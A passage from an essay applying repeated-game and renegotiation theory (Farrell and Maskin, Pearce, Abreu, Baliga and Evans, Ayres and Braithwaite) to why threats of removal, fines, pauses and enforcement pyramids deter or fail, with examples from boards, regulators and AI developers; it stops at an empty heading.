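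This reply is a good defence of how targets ought to reason, but it is less useful to an overseer. Argentina did rely on the record, and it invaded. An overseer wants to prevent the breach, and gains little from proving afterwards that the target judged wrongly.

Some observers even draw conclusions from cases that have nothing to do with them. Yarhi-Milo notes in Foreign Affairs that Ronald Reagan improved Soviet leaders' opinion of his resolve when he fired striking air traffic controllers in 1981. The firings had no bearing on the military balance and very little on American interests abroad.

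How far an overseer can rely on repairing a failed threat probably depends on whether the target can see what went wrong. If a court blocked a ban because the statute didn't authorise it, developers can read the new statute and largely disregard the old defeat. If a company escaped through a foreign subsidiary, they can check whether that route is still open. But they can't inspect the resolve of directors who gave way under pressure. Lining up a successor and raising money will help such a board, but a target still has good reason to judge how long the same directors would hold out next time by how long they held out before.

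## The view that a threat is empty if both sides gain by forgiving

The directors who gave way gained by it, and so did the chief executive they took back. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argued in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that a shared gain of this kind can make a threat worthless before anyone tests it. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray made the same argument that year, having reached the same basic definition independently.

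In the running example, removal after a breach would make the target lose 10 and the overseer lose 3. If they both overlook the breach and the target goes back to complying, neither loses anything more. So the target can suggest that they overlook it "just this once", a phrase from Farrell and Maskin's short companion piece, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), and the overseer has every reason to agree. A target who expects this has no reason to comply in the first place.

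Repetition can make a threat credible in the sense of subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if carrying it out would hurt the party that made it. But this means only that neither party would ever gain by departing from the plan alone. Two parties who can talk to each other may want to depart from it together.

Ray has an example in which talking makes both players worse off. They meet twice, and each time both choose A, B or C.

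| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| First player: B | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First player: C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

At the second meeting, both playing B and both playing C are each stable, since neither player gains by switching alone. So the players can plan to play A at the first meeting, then B at the second if both played A, or C if one of them didn't. A player who cheats gains 1 at the first meeting and loses 2 at the second, so the plan works if the second meeting counts at least half as much as the first. If both keep to the plan, each gets 4 + 3 = 7.

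If the two can talk before the second meeting, they will play B there even after one of them has cheated, because both prefer 3 to 1. Cheating then has no penalty, so neither can trust the other to play A at the first meeting. They play B both times and get 6 each.

### Grim trigger and penance

Whether forgiveness is tempting depends on the punishment. Farrell and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or cheats, is a good test of this.

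| | Other cooperates | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player cheats | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Under a grim trigger, cooperating for ever is worth 2/(1 − *δ*), where *δ* is again the discount factor, while cheating brings 3 once and then nothing. Players therefore cooperate if

2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3, which means *δ* ≥ 1/3.

Once the punishment has begun, neither would return to cooperation alone, but both would be delighted to return together.

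The alternative is one round of penance after a breach, in which the offender cooperates while the other player cheats. Both then go back to cooperating. If the offender refuses, the penance starts again in the next round.

The offender faces two equal temptations under this plan. Cheating on a cooperative round gains 1 now (3 instead of 2) and loses 3 in the next round (−1 instead of 2). Refusing to do penance also gains 1 now (0 instead of −1) and loses 3 in the next round, because the offender is still doing penance when it could have been cooperating. In both cases the offender behaves if 3*δ* ≥ 1, so penance works for any discount factor *δ* of at least 1/3, as the grim trigger does. Farrell and Maskin note that in this game the need to resist renegotiation doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain.

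For more patient players, the two plans are very different after a breach. These are their values from the next round onwards with a discount factor of 0.9.

| After a breach | Offender | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| They forgive and cooperate | 20 | 20 |
| They carry out the grim trigger | 0 | 0 |
| They carry out one round of penance | 17 | 21 |

Under the grim trigger, each player gains 20 by forgiving. Under penance, forgiving would save the offender 3 but lose the other player 1, so the other player would refuse. Penance is the milder punishment but the more believable one, because the player who imposes it gains more by imposing it than by forgiving.

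In 1983, Farrell conjectured that no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would survive renegotiation. Eric van Damme disproved this in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone.

### Farrell and Maskin's theorem

Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation it can lead to is worse for both players than another it can lead to. The penance plan passes this test, but the grim trigger fails because both players prefer its cooperative phase to its punishment phase.

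A bad plan can pass the test. If both players cheat in every round whatever happens, their prospects never change, so no part of the plan is better for them to switch to. In the running example, a plan in which the target always breaches and the overseer never responds would also pass.

The useful question is which agreements can pass, and Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 answers it. Suppose the parties agree on a payoff per round of *v* for the target and *w* for the overseer, each more than that party could secure without the agreement. To punish the target, they switch for some rounds to another pair of actions, *a*. Let *C*(*a*) be the most the target can get in a round by resisting, which means responding to the overseer's part of *a* in whatever way suits the target best. Let *G*(*a*) be what the overseer gets when both play their parts. The theorem requires

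*C*(*a*) < *v* and *G*(*a*) ≥ *w*.

While the punishment lasts, the target must get less than its agreed payoff, even if it resists, and the overseer must get at least its own agreed payoff. A second pair of actions must do the same with the roles reversed, in case the overseer breaks the agreement.

If suitable pairs of actions exist, patient enough players can sustain the agreement. To punish the target, they play *a* for a fixed number of rounds, starting again if the target resists, and then return to normal. As the punishment proceeds, the target's prospects improve and the overseer's get no better, so they never both want to end it early. In the prisoner's dilemma, penance gives *C*(*a*) = 0, below 2, and *G*(*a*) = 3, above 2.

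The theorem's converse matters more to an overseer. Whatever the discount factor, an agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof only if it meets these conditions, except that *C*(*a*) may equal *v*. Patience therefore can't make a punishment credible if it leaves the overseer worse off than the agreement did.

Thirty years later, *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrected a faulty step in the first half of the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter. The second half still holds, and *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026) gives a more direct proof of it that covers every two-player game.

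### Why removal usually fails the test

In the running example, compliance gives both sides 0, so *v* and *w* are both 0. A target that can't evade removal gets −10 however it responds, so removal easily meets the first condition. The overseer gets −3, which is less than 0, so removal fails the second.

The theorem is about a game that goes on for ever, whereas a removal ends the relationship. It applies directly to an overseer who must keep the target out every round, at a loss each time. But the same reasoning applies to a single permanent removal, because both sides would still rather forgive.

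Most dismissals and shutdowns probably have this problem, because they end something that both sides value. A company that fires its chief executive loses whatever the chief executive was good at, and an operator that shuts down an AI system loses the work the system was doing. In the penance plan, by contrast, the offender keeps working and the other player gets the benefit, which is one reason to consider fines and short penalties.

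An overseer can pass the test if it has a good enough replacement. Suppose a board has a successor who would be worth 4 more to the company than the present chief executive. Removal then brings the board −3 + 4 = +1, and the chief executive has nothing to offer in exchange for forgiveness. Similarly, a regulator loses little by revoking one of ten similar licences if the other nine companies can serve the same customers, but it loses much more by revoking the only one.

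But a board with such a good successor would also gain by firing a chief executive who had done nothing wrong. The chief executive can therefore easily believe the board's threat, but not its assurance that good conduct will keep the job safe. Farrell and Maskin avoid this difficulty by assuming that both players see exactly what happened, so an overseer who punishes without cause can expect punishment in return. When the facts are in dispute, an overseer who gains from punishing has a motive to find a breach.

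It may be enough for the overseer to lose nothing. Ray describes a lender who can tell a borrower which of two projects to invest in. The lender earns the same interest from either, but the borrower earns more from one. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and a borrower who defaults suffers a fixed penalty worth 11. On its own, that penalty supports a loan of 10, because the borrower would have to repay 11.

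If another loan will follow, the lender can also threaten to insist on the poorer project next time. Suppose that would cost the borrower 2.2. The lender can now safely lend 12, since repaying 13.2 is no worse for the borrower than defaulting. The borrower can't talk the lender out of this threat, because the lender has nothing to gain by relenting. With more rounds to come, the loans can keep growing until one is too big for the poorer project to absorb. Insisting on that project would then mean a smaller loan, and so less interest for the lender too. Both sides would rather use the better project, so the threat is empty, and the loan in the round before falls back to 10. In Ray's model, cooperation can break down periodically in this way even though nobody has defaulted.

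An overseer who depends on the target for information is in a particularly weak position. Kivinen and Kuzmics consider a politician advised by a long-serving official who alone has the relevant facts. The politician can't fire the official, and wouldn't want to. The politician's obvious threat is to never believe the official again after one lie. Carrying it out would leave the politician ignorant and the official without influence, so both would rather start afresh.

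Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that if the politician and the official disagree even slightly about what to do, no weakly renegotiation-proof plan gives the politician anything close to the best possible result, however patient they both are. By the theorem's second condition, if the politician already gets the best possible result, punishing the official must leave the politician just as well off. That is only possible if the official tells the truth and the politician acts on it fully, but then the punishment doesn't hurt the official, who can also gain by lying. In the best plan that works, the official tells the truth and the politician makes some concessions on the decision. A regulator that relies on a developer's own test results may have to make similar concessions to keep the developer honest.

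### Onlookers and failed uses

These results concern two parties, but most removals are watched by others who face the same threat. If later targets will all breach once this offender is forgiven, a patient enough overseer loses more by forgiving than by removing, as in the chain-store game with no last round. Of the two, only the offender then gains from forgiveness.

The overseer might try to persuade the later targets to treat this case as an exception. They have no reason to agree, because each gains 2 from an unpunished breach and nothing from complying. So the later targets' response to a soft overseer survives renegotiation, as the penance plan does. An audience can therefore make a threat credible even when the overseer and the offender would have settled on forgiveness without one.

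This works only if the audience finds out. A board and a chief executive who settle quietly can both gain without anyone else learning from it. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions suit games with more than two players, because smaller groups could make their own deals.

Where the argument does apply, a failed use shows that the threat was already empty. In the 1982 reputation models, a back-down damages a threat by revealing what kind of overseer the target faces. Here the two sides forgave because they both gained by it, and they would have gained just as much before anyone tested the threat. A target that had worked this out already put the chance of removal at zero and learns nothing from the failure. The failure makes a target harder to deter only if it had wrongly believed it might be removed.

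This view also implies a different remedy, which is to make removing the chief executive less harmful to the board. That is consistent with Press's emphasis on interests. Appointing sterner directors won't help if they stand to lose as much from a removal as their predecessors did, unless they prefer punishing. The view barely applies when a court blocked the removal or the target evaded it, because the overseer never agreed to forgive.

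### Disagreements among the theorists

Weak renegotiation-proofness compares the parts of a plan only with each other. Two parties in the middle of a punishment might think of a different plan that they both prefer. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that almost every two-player game has a weakly renegotiation-proof plan that starts out efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for both players. But its punishments may be wasteful, and the players may want to abandon the plan when they have to carry one out.

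Farrell and Maskin therefore defined a stricter test. A plan is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and never reaches a point where both players would prefer another plan that also passes it. The penance plan meets this standard when the players are patient, because there is no stage at which both could do better.

Other games have no plan that passes the strong test. Farrell and Maskin's example is two firms that compete on price and would like to share a monopoly profit. Even under the weak test, they can share it only if each gets at least about 32%. A firm with a smaller share has so little to lose that its rival can't punish it without giving up some of its own larger share. If the firms are patient, no plan passes the strong test, because with every plan that passes the weak test, at some point both firms would prefer another one.

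It would be odd to conclude that such firms can't do anything. Farrell and Maskin concede that the strong test may demand too much, since the tempting alternative might not be credible either. Bernheim and Ray responded by letting players reject a tempting alternative because of its own flaws. Players partway through plan P who prefer plan Q can still stick with P if Q would at some point lead them to prefer P, either directly or through other plans. At least one set of plans always passes this test, though the reasoning may not convince someone who is about to lose 3.

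Pearce disagreed that a threat is empty whenever both sides would gain by forgiving. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (1987), he argued that cooperation in repeated games depends on the past affecting what people expect, so the past must also affect which promises they believe after a breach. His test allows a punishment that hurts both sides. As Farrell and Maskin describe it, he rules out a punishment only if some other workable plan, even at that plan's worst moment, is better for both players.

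With a discount factor of 0.9, the grim trigger fails this test as well, because it leaves both players with 0, while the penance plan never leaves either player with less than 17. Pearce objects that the punishment is needlessly harsh, whereas Farrell and Maskin object that both players would like to cancel it. The difference matters for removal. If no milder penalty would deter the target, a removal that loses the overseer 3 could pass Pearce's test, because the two sides have no better plan that would still deter the target, but it would still fail Farrell and Maskin's.

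Pearce seems to have the stronger argument for an overseer who thinks ahead. The target offers to go back to complying, but if breaches lead to forgiveness, it has no reason to comply next time either. An overseer who forgives would then face a series of further breaches, losing 5 each time. Farrell and Maskin could reply that people often do believe "just this once", and that their argument requires only a believable promise. The economists David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn later studied the question in the laboratory.

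Matthew Rabin's *Reneging and Renegotiation* includes the doubt about such promises in its model. Once a player has cheated, others are likely to distrust any promise it makes not to cheat again. In the running example, with one more round to come, an overseer that forgives loses 5 if the target breaches again and nothing if it doesn't, while an overseer that removes the target loses 3. The overseer should therefore prefer removal if it thinks the chance of another breach is above 60%. With several rounds to come, a lower chance could be enough. Distrust makes the punishment easier to carry out, and Rabin finds that his model allows much more cooperation in some games than the 1989 theories do. In other games it rules out efficient plans that those theories would allow, even when the players are very patient.

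Rabin's result may partly depend on what the breach reveals. A chief executive who missed a reporting deadline may easily persuade people that it won't happen again, but one who hid bad test results will struggle to do so.

Other theorists asked whether proposing forgiveness might be dangerous. Geir Asheim suggested an early version of this idea in 1989. Suppose an offender proposes to skip a punishment that would hurt both sides. The other player can pretend to agree, cheat the offender, and then insist on returning to the original plan. Both players departed from that plan, so neither deserves punishment under it, and the cheating goes unpunished. An offender who expects this won't make the proposal.

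*Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) developed the idea further, using the example of two coworkers, Ann and Bob, who get on badly and receive 0.5 each. If they cooperated, they would receive 1 each, so Bob would gain by accepting if Ann proposed it. But suppose that refusing would move them to an arrangement that gives him 2 and her nothing. Bob would then refuse, so Ann keeps quiet. They go on getting 0.5 each, even though they understand the situation perfectly and can talk as much as they like.

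The same thing could keep a removal in place. Suppose a dismissed chief executive asks to come back, and everyone takes the request as a sign of desperation. The board might then be able to refuse and dictate harsher severance terms, and a chief executive who expected this might not ask. Safronov and Strulovici find that such arrangements depend on conflict between the parties. If cooperating is the best outcome for both, as when two people only want to meet in the same place, the party receiving a proposal to cooperate gains nothing by refusing, so the proposal succeeds. Money can make agreement harder, since the parties can then fine whoever makes a proposal and reward whoever rejects it.

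This may not help an overseer much. The arrangement has to favour the overseer after a refusal, but many boards would be worse off after turning down a popular chief executive, so the board would be the side with reason to fear proposing anything.

*A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) adds the possibility that the two sides may fail to agree, which the 1989 theories left out. In its model, the players bargain in each round and can pay each other. If the talks break down, they may do badly until they next bargain, as when workers strike or a firm locks them out. The side that fears disagreement less, or bargains better, gets more of what they save by agreeing. Plans of this kind exist at every discount factor, which solves the non-existence problem.

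Bargaining power can decide whether a threat works. In the earlier example, with one round of penance and a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the offender can buy forgiveness. Penance leaves the offender with 17 and the other player with 21, while forgiving gives them 20 each, so the other player will accept any payment of at least 1, and the offender would pay up to 3. If they split the gain equally, the offender pays 2 and keeps 18. Cheating is then worth 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2, which is less than the 20 from cooperating, so the threat still deters. If the offender bargains better and pays only 1, cheating is worth 3 + 0.9 × 19 = 20.1, and the threat fails. An executive whom both staff and investors support might get similarly easy terms.

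A target with too little bargaining power is also hard to deter. In an earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson study an employer and a worker who can choose to make an effort. Suppose the effort costs the worker 1 and brings the employer 3, leaving a gain of 2. If they share the gain equally, a worker in good standing gets 1 a round, and the worst punishment takes all of that away. The worker then makes the effort if the discount factor is at least 0.5. A worker who gets only a tenth of the gain has 0.2 a round to lose, and the required discount factor rises to 0.83. A worker who gets none of it has nothing to lose and won't make the effort, however patient. An overseer who leaves the target with little reason to stay may therefore find that the threat of removal no longer deters it.

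## The view that smaller, repeatable penalties keep a threat alive

In the penance plan, the offender accepts a bad round because both players will cooperate again afterwards. A chief executive facing dismissal has no such reason to accept the penalty. Dismissal is usually a one-shot punishment, a penalty that an overseer can use only once because it ends the relationship or uses up the power.

An overseer also can't try out removal in a small case. A regulator whose only power is to revoke licences can't partly revoke one over a late report, so it will probably first use the power in a major dispute, against a company that has strong reason to fight. If the attempt fails, the regulator has no milder penalty to use, and must either try to revoke the licence again or tolerate the breach.

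The proposed remedy is a set of graded penalties, which rise in severity and which the overseer can use more than once.

### A pause compared with a removal

After one failure, the target in the earlier example put the chance of a lasting removal at about 19%. Suppose the overseer can instead pause one product release for a few months. The target puts the chance of a pause at 80%. If it happens, the target loses 3 and the overseer loses 0.5.

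| | Removal after one failure | Pause on one release |
|---|---|---|
| Target's loss | 10 | 3 |
| Overseer's loss | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of the penalty after a breach | 19% | 80% |
| Target's expected loss from the penalty | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Target's gain from the breach | 2 | 2 |
| Target's choice | Breaches | Complies |
| Chance needed to deter | 20% | 67% |

The pause is the better threat only if the target thinks it is more than 3.3 times as likely as removal. If the target thought the two were equally likely, removal would be much more frightening, so this is not an argument for mild penalties in general.

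An overseer may well be much likelier to carry out a threat of a pause than a threat of removal, because it loses so little by doing so. In the chain-store game with no last round, an overseer needed a discount factor of at least 0.375 before removal was worth its loss of 3. If a pause loses the overseer only 0.5, a factor of about 0.09 is enough, so even a director who is about to leave the board and gives little weight to later rounds might impose one.

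Smaller penalties also let the overseer build up a record. Suppose 16 of its 20 attempted pauses have held, and targets take that 80% success rate as the chance that the next one will hold. One more failure lowers their estimate to 76%, and it would take five failures in a row to bring it below two-thirds. If the overseer's first removal fails, the same method puts the chance that the next one will succeed at zero.

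Research on how people perceive risk gives this some support. Tyler (2024) explains in *Perceptual Deterrence* that being punished matters because it shapes how likely people later think punishment is. Sousa (2010) found in an experiment, reported in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, that sanctions failed to make players contribute to a common pool when enforcement was unlikely and free-riders often escaped. Sousa concluded that people have to see punishment used before they fear it. If companies react the same way, a 19% chance of removal may deter even less than the calculation suggests. However, a company with a legal department may take unlikely penalties more seriously than players in a laboratory.

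The 80% is only an assumption, however. The target might ignore the pause, or talk the overseer out of it.

### Penalties that restart

The penance plan starts again if the offender resists. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) had already used the same rule in plans for repeated games in general. Each plan specifies how the players normally behave and one punishment for each player. If a player departs from normal behaviour, or from any punishment under way, that player's own punishment starts from the beginning. Abreu proved that if players don't randomise, these plans can support every outcome of any subgame-perfect equilibrium, so more elaborate schedules of penalties can't support any others.

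Suppose that a breach always leads to a one-round pause, after which everything returns to normal. A breach gains the target 2 now and loses it 3 in the next round, so a target with a discount factor of at least two-thirds complies. If the target launches its product during the pause, it avoids some of the loss, but the pause starts again in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, that second pause is equivalent to losing 2.7 now, so the target complies with the first pause unless launching would save it more than 2.7 of the 3. A target that could ignore every pause completely would save all 3, and restarting the pause would have no effect.

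The overseer also needs a reason to carry out the penalty. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of course notes on cartels, describes a "carrot and stick" plan for firms that have agreed to keep production low and prices high. If one firm produces too much, they all flood the market for one round and then return to the agreement. The flood hurts every firm, but a firm that refuses to join in only brings on another round. Similarly, if targets treated a skipped pause as permission to breach in the next round, the overseer would save 0.5 now and lose 5 later.

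A short penalty of this kind can deter better than a permanent one. Under a grim trigger, the firms return to ordinary competition for ever but still make some profit, whereas flooding the market can leave them with none. For two firms with no production costs, the formulas in the notes imply that the grim trigger sustains the monopoly price only if the discount factor is at least 0.53, while one round of flooding sustains it at 0.125.

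Abreu's plans apply the same penalty to every breach by a given player, however small the breach, and he writes in the abstract that there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". This works in the model because nobody breaches by accident. The rule would be hard to defend to a company that had filed one report a day late.

The overseer also still loses 0.5 from every pause, and nothing in Abreu's plans stops it and the target from agreeing to skip one.

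### Fines paid to the overseer

A fine can remove the overseer's reason to forgive. If the target has to pay the overseer 1 on top of the pause, the target loses 4 and the overseer gains 0.5. The overseer then does at least as well by punishing as it did under the agreement, so the penalty meets the condition in Farrell and Maskin's theorem, which removal did not meet.

The target could still suggest a deal that is better for both, such as paying 2 to skip the pause. The overseer would then gain 2 instead of 0.5, and the target would lose 2 instead of 4. If the overseer always accepts, a target that gains 2 from a breach pays only 2 later, so it will commit the breach if it discounts the future at all.

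Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, construct a punishment that the offender cannot bargain its way out of. For one round after a breach, the offender pays a fine and both players act in a way that is bad for the offender. They then return to the conduct that produces the highest total payoff, but the offender keeps paying the other player in every round. These terms last unless someone breaches again, and they leave the offender with hardly more than it could secure without any agreement. The offender cannot offer the punisher a better deal, because the punisher already gets at least as much as any credible agreement could give it.

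Some games have no plan that passes Farrell and Maskin's strong test. Baliga and Evans prove that when players can pay each other, almost every two-player game with a finite number of actions has such a plan, provided the players are patient and rich enough. "Rich enough" means that each player's income per round is more than three times the largest gain or loss in the game itself.

Fines can't deter on their own, because the offender can refuse to pay. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose the players try to cooperate in every round and punish cheating only with fines. Either could cheat every time, ignore the fines and get 3 a round. The two would therefore need at least 6 a round between them to keep cooperating, but cooperation produces only 4. A fine works only if refusing to pay it leads to something worse. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) study voluntary payments in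 games whose circumstances change over time, and find that the best punishments also have a stick-and-carrot structure.

In practice, the money from a fine has to go to whoever might otherwise forgive the offence. A fine paid to the treasury doesn't help an agency that has spent half its legal budget on the case. But an agency that keeps the fine gains from punishing, so companies that comply have less assurance that they won't be fined.

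Baliga and Evans also consider whether an offender might reject such harsh terms as unfair, even if refusing made it worse off. They reply that the terms may not be unfair to an offender that voluntarily entered the agreement it broke. A company that needed a licence to stay in business might not think it had agreed voluntarily.

### The enforcement pyramid

In the theory so far, an overseer imposes whatever penalty serves its interests, but Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) point out in *Responsive Regulation* that it may also need public approval. They observe that some agencies' only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a licence. Using it may mean taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible except for the most extraordinary offences. A very severe law can therefore go largely unenforced, which they compare to juries refusing to convict when they think the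 sentence is excessive.

Their alternative is an enforcement pyramid. In their example, the regulator starts with persuasion, then sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine. If these fail, it moves on to criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and finally permanent revocation. The regulator moves up the pyramid when the company resists and back down when it cooperates. They draw it as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

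Unlike Abreu's plans, the pyramid fits the penalty to the conduct. This makes each step easier to defend in public, and it changes what a company gains by stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that when enforcement is open to negotiation, a company may do best to hold out even if complying would be worthwhile. Delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. Under a pyramid, a company that delays faces a more severe penalty.

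Ayres and Braithwaite also borrow Abreu's idea that the offender should help with its own punishment. Their example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which persuaded the brokerage E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf to pay for independent lawyers. The lawyers reported publicly on misconduct and on the need to dismiss or demote the senior managers responsible. The companies cooperated because resisting could have led to something worse, and the commission saved its staff for other cases. An AI regulator could similarly offer a developer a short pause if it pays for an outside investigation, and threaten a longer one if it refuses.

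Starting gently also helps an overseer that depends on the target for information. Braithwaite watched coal-mine safety directors and nursing-home managers take inspectors aside and tell them what head office had refused to fix. Inspectors who arrived looking for someone to punish learned much less. However, Ayres and Braithwaite think informants talk partly because they fear punishment themselves, so an agency that never punished anyone would also learn less.

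### Concentrating a limited capacity to punish

A regulator may have a full range of penalties but only enough staff to pursue one case at a time. Kleiman (2009) explains this difficulty in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* with a game based on work with Beau Kilmer. Al and Bob are subject to a rule. Complying costs $10, the penalty for a violation is $15, and the authorities can punish only one violation per round.

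If Al and Bob both break the rule, each has an even chance of being punished. Each man's expected loss is then $7.50, less than the $10 that complying would cost. Al chooses first and knows that Bob will break the rule if Al does, so both break it every round and one of them is punished.

Now suppose the authorities announce that if both break the rule, they will punish Al. Al complies, because he would certainly lose $15 if he didn't. This leaves the authorities free to punish Bob, so Bob complies too, and nobody is punished. The same reasoning works for any number of people if the authorities rank them all in advance. According to the abstract reproduced in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), concentrating sanctions this way can require less punishment than random or "equal opportunity" enforcement.

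The pause in the running example works the same way. If two developers both breach and the regulator can pause only one, each expects to lose 1.5 from the possible pause and gain 2 from the breach, so neither is deterred. If the regulator has said whose release it would pause first, that developer is certain to lose 3 by breaching, so it complies. The regulator can then use its one pause on the other developer, which complies for the same reason.

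A failed use does more damage at the top of such a list than at the bottom. The developer ranked first complies only if it thinks a pause is at least 67% likely. If a court defeat lowers its estimate below that, it breaches and ties up the regulator's staff, so the other developer can breach safely. Kleiman notes that the authorities could just as well have put Bob first. A regulator can therefore start with the company it is most confident of beating, even if another company worries it more.

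Kleiman argues that a temporary increase in enforcement capacity can have a lasting effect, because once most people comply, the authorities need to punish very few. The reverse should also be possible. One long, unsuccessful case against a large company could leave so many other breaches unpunished that breaking the rules becomes normal, and it might stay normal after the case ended. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, also find that more than one stable level of crime is possible when enforcement resources are fixed in advance, and they give this as a reason not to punish moderate offences with the maximum penalty.

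### Companies that would rather pay

A target may accept small penalties if it gains enough from a breach. If a breach gained it 4 instead of 2, an 80% chance of losing 3, which is an expected loss of 2.4, would no longer deter it. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that if even the harshest available penalty is too small, a bold enough company can reach a point where it gains more from breaking the rules than it could lose from any penalty.

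Their remedy is to escalate. Suppose a second breach leads to a pause twice as long, which would make the target lose 6, and the target again puts the chance of the pause at 80%. The target expects to gain 1.6 from the first breach but lose 0.8 on the second, so it breaches once and stops. One breach may be tolerable if it is a late safety report, but not if it is publishing the weights of a dangerous model, which nobody can recall. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, describes starting at the bottom of the pyramid as a presumption, and publishing such weights seems a good case for setting it aside.

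Large companies can also absorb fines that would ruin small ones. To address this, an overseer can tie the fine to revenue or use pauses, which generally cost a company more when they delay a bigger product. Wealth isn't an obstacle in itself, and Baliga and Evans's result even depends on the parties being able to afford large fines.

A more serious problem is that some targets can fight back. A company with a large legal department can contest every small penalty, so a pause that should lose the overseer 0.5 ends up losing it 2 or 3. A pause would then have much the same weakness as a removal. Braithwaite accepts that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations and recommends "networked escalation", in which a regulator brings in more outside organisations as it escalates.

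Some regulators have managed with weak penalties by making them sound worse than they were. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a 1984 study by Keith Hawkins of British water-pollution inspectors, who could threaten only tiny fines. The inspectors talked instead about the humiliation of appearing in court, and made each step towards prosecution seem inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that an agency could keep up this bluff for long in a country as litigious as the United States.

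### Whether the lower steps depend on the top

Ayres and Braithwaite largely think that graded penalties work only while people still believe in removal. If so, such penalties would be a poor remedy for a failed removal. They argue that persuasion succeeds because a severe penalty lies behind it, and that the more severe this final penalty is, the more cases will end at the bottom of the pyramid. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, makes a similar point about taxpayers, who generally comply with persuasion and education but know that the authority can use force.

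Their evidence comes from a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One group had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or closing broadcasters, but almost never used them or even prosecuted anyone. Observers called the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal's approach "regulation by raised eyebrows". But the authors say the data can't show how effective these agencies were. An agency might also leave its powers unused because the companies it regulates have won it over.

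Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that an agency with a powerful but rarely used sanction is vulnerable to a court defeat or a political retreat the first time it tries to use it. Doubts about one of an agency's powers may spread to the others. In 1987 the chairman of the Broadcasting Tribunal said that gaps in the law had made it "a toothless tiger". Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether broadcasters then took the tribunal less seriously even where its powers were intact.

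How much a failed removal weakens the threat of a pause probably depends on who carries out the pause. Suppose the overseer can only order the target to stop, and the only penalty for refusing is a removal that the target thinks 19% likely. The target expects to lose 3 by obeying and 1.9 by refusing, so it refuses. The overseer then can't expect anyone to think a pause 80% likely. But if the overseer can impose the pause itself, for instance by withholding an approval that the release needs, it doesn't need the threat of removal. An overseer whose attempt at removal has just failed should therefore begin with the penalties it can impose without the target's help.

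Using smaller penalties may also restore some belief in removal. After the failure, the target put the chance that the overseer was committed at 22%, and removal deters only if that chance is at least 25%. Suppose a committed overseer makes a pause last 95% of the time and an uncommitted one 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one lasting pause raises the 22% to just under 25%, and a second raises it to 28%. A lasting removal would raise it to 58% at once. Pauses raise it more slowly because they lose the overseer so little that most uncommitted overseers would also make them last. This calculation assumes that an overseer who is firm about pauses is more likely to be firm about removal, which a target might reasonably doubt.

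Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid for whole industries. The lowest level is self-regulation, and the second is rules that companies write themselves and the government enforces. The third level is ordinary government rules, which let officials decide whether to punish a breach. At the top level, officials must punish every breach, which Ayres and Braithwaite compare to an army burning the bridges behind it.

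## The view that the overseer must give up the choice to forgive

An army that burns its bridges must fight even if its generals later want to retreat. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, drew the general lesson that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." The overseer in the running example would rather not remove the target after a breach, but before any breach it would like removal to be unavoidable. A target who is certain that a breach would lead to removal complies, and the overseer then loses nothing.

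### How an overseer can bind itself

Schelling gives the example of a police officer who carries numbered traffic tickets that nobody can erase. Once the officer has written down the licence number, the driver gains nothing by arguing. Yale similarly protected its instructors by barring them from changing a grade after recording it. A regulator could issue licences that lapse every year unless the developer passes an outside test. The regulator would then have to change the rules to forgive a failure, whereas under a permanent licence it can forgive by doing nothing.

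An overseer can also hand the decision to someone else. Schelling suggests an agent whose salary or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

Suppose a board gives an outside panel the power to dismiss the chief executive. The panel's members lose nothing if the chief executive leaves, but they look foolish if they ignore a breach. After a breach, the chief executive can offer to resume good work, which would tempt the board but wouldn't benefit the panel. This arrangement avoids Farrell and Maskin's objection that a punishment isn't credible if the punisher would do better by forgiving. The board would still lose 3 from the removal, but the panel makes the decision.

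However, binding the overseer makes another attempt more likely without improving its chance of success. Take the earlier target who, after one failure, saw a 50% chance of another attempt and a 30% chance that it would succeed. If a panel is certain to act, the chance of a lasting removal rises from 15% to 30%, and the target complies. But if the courts would uphold only one removal in ten, the chance is just 10% even when an attempt is certain, and the target breaches.

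### Who can undo the commitment

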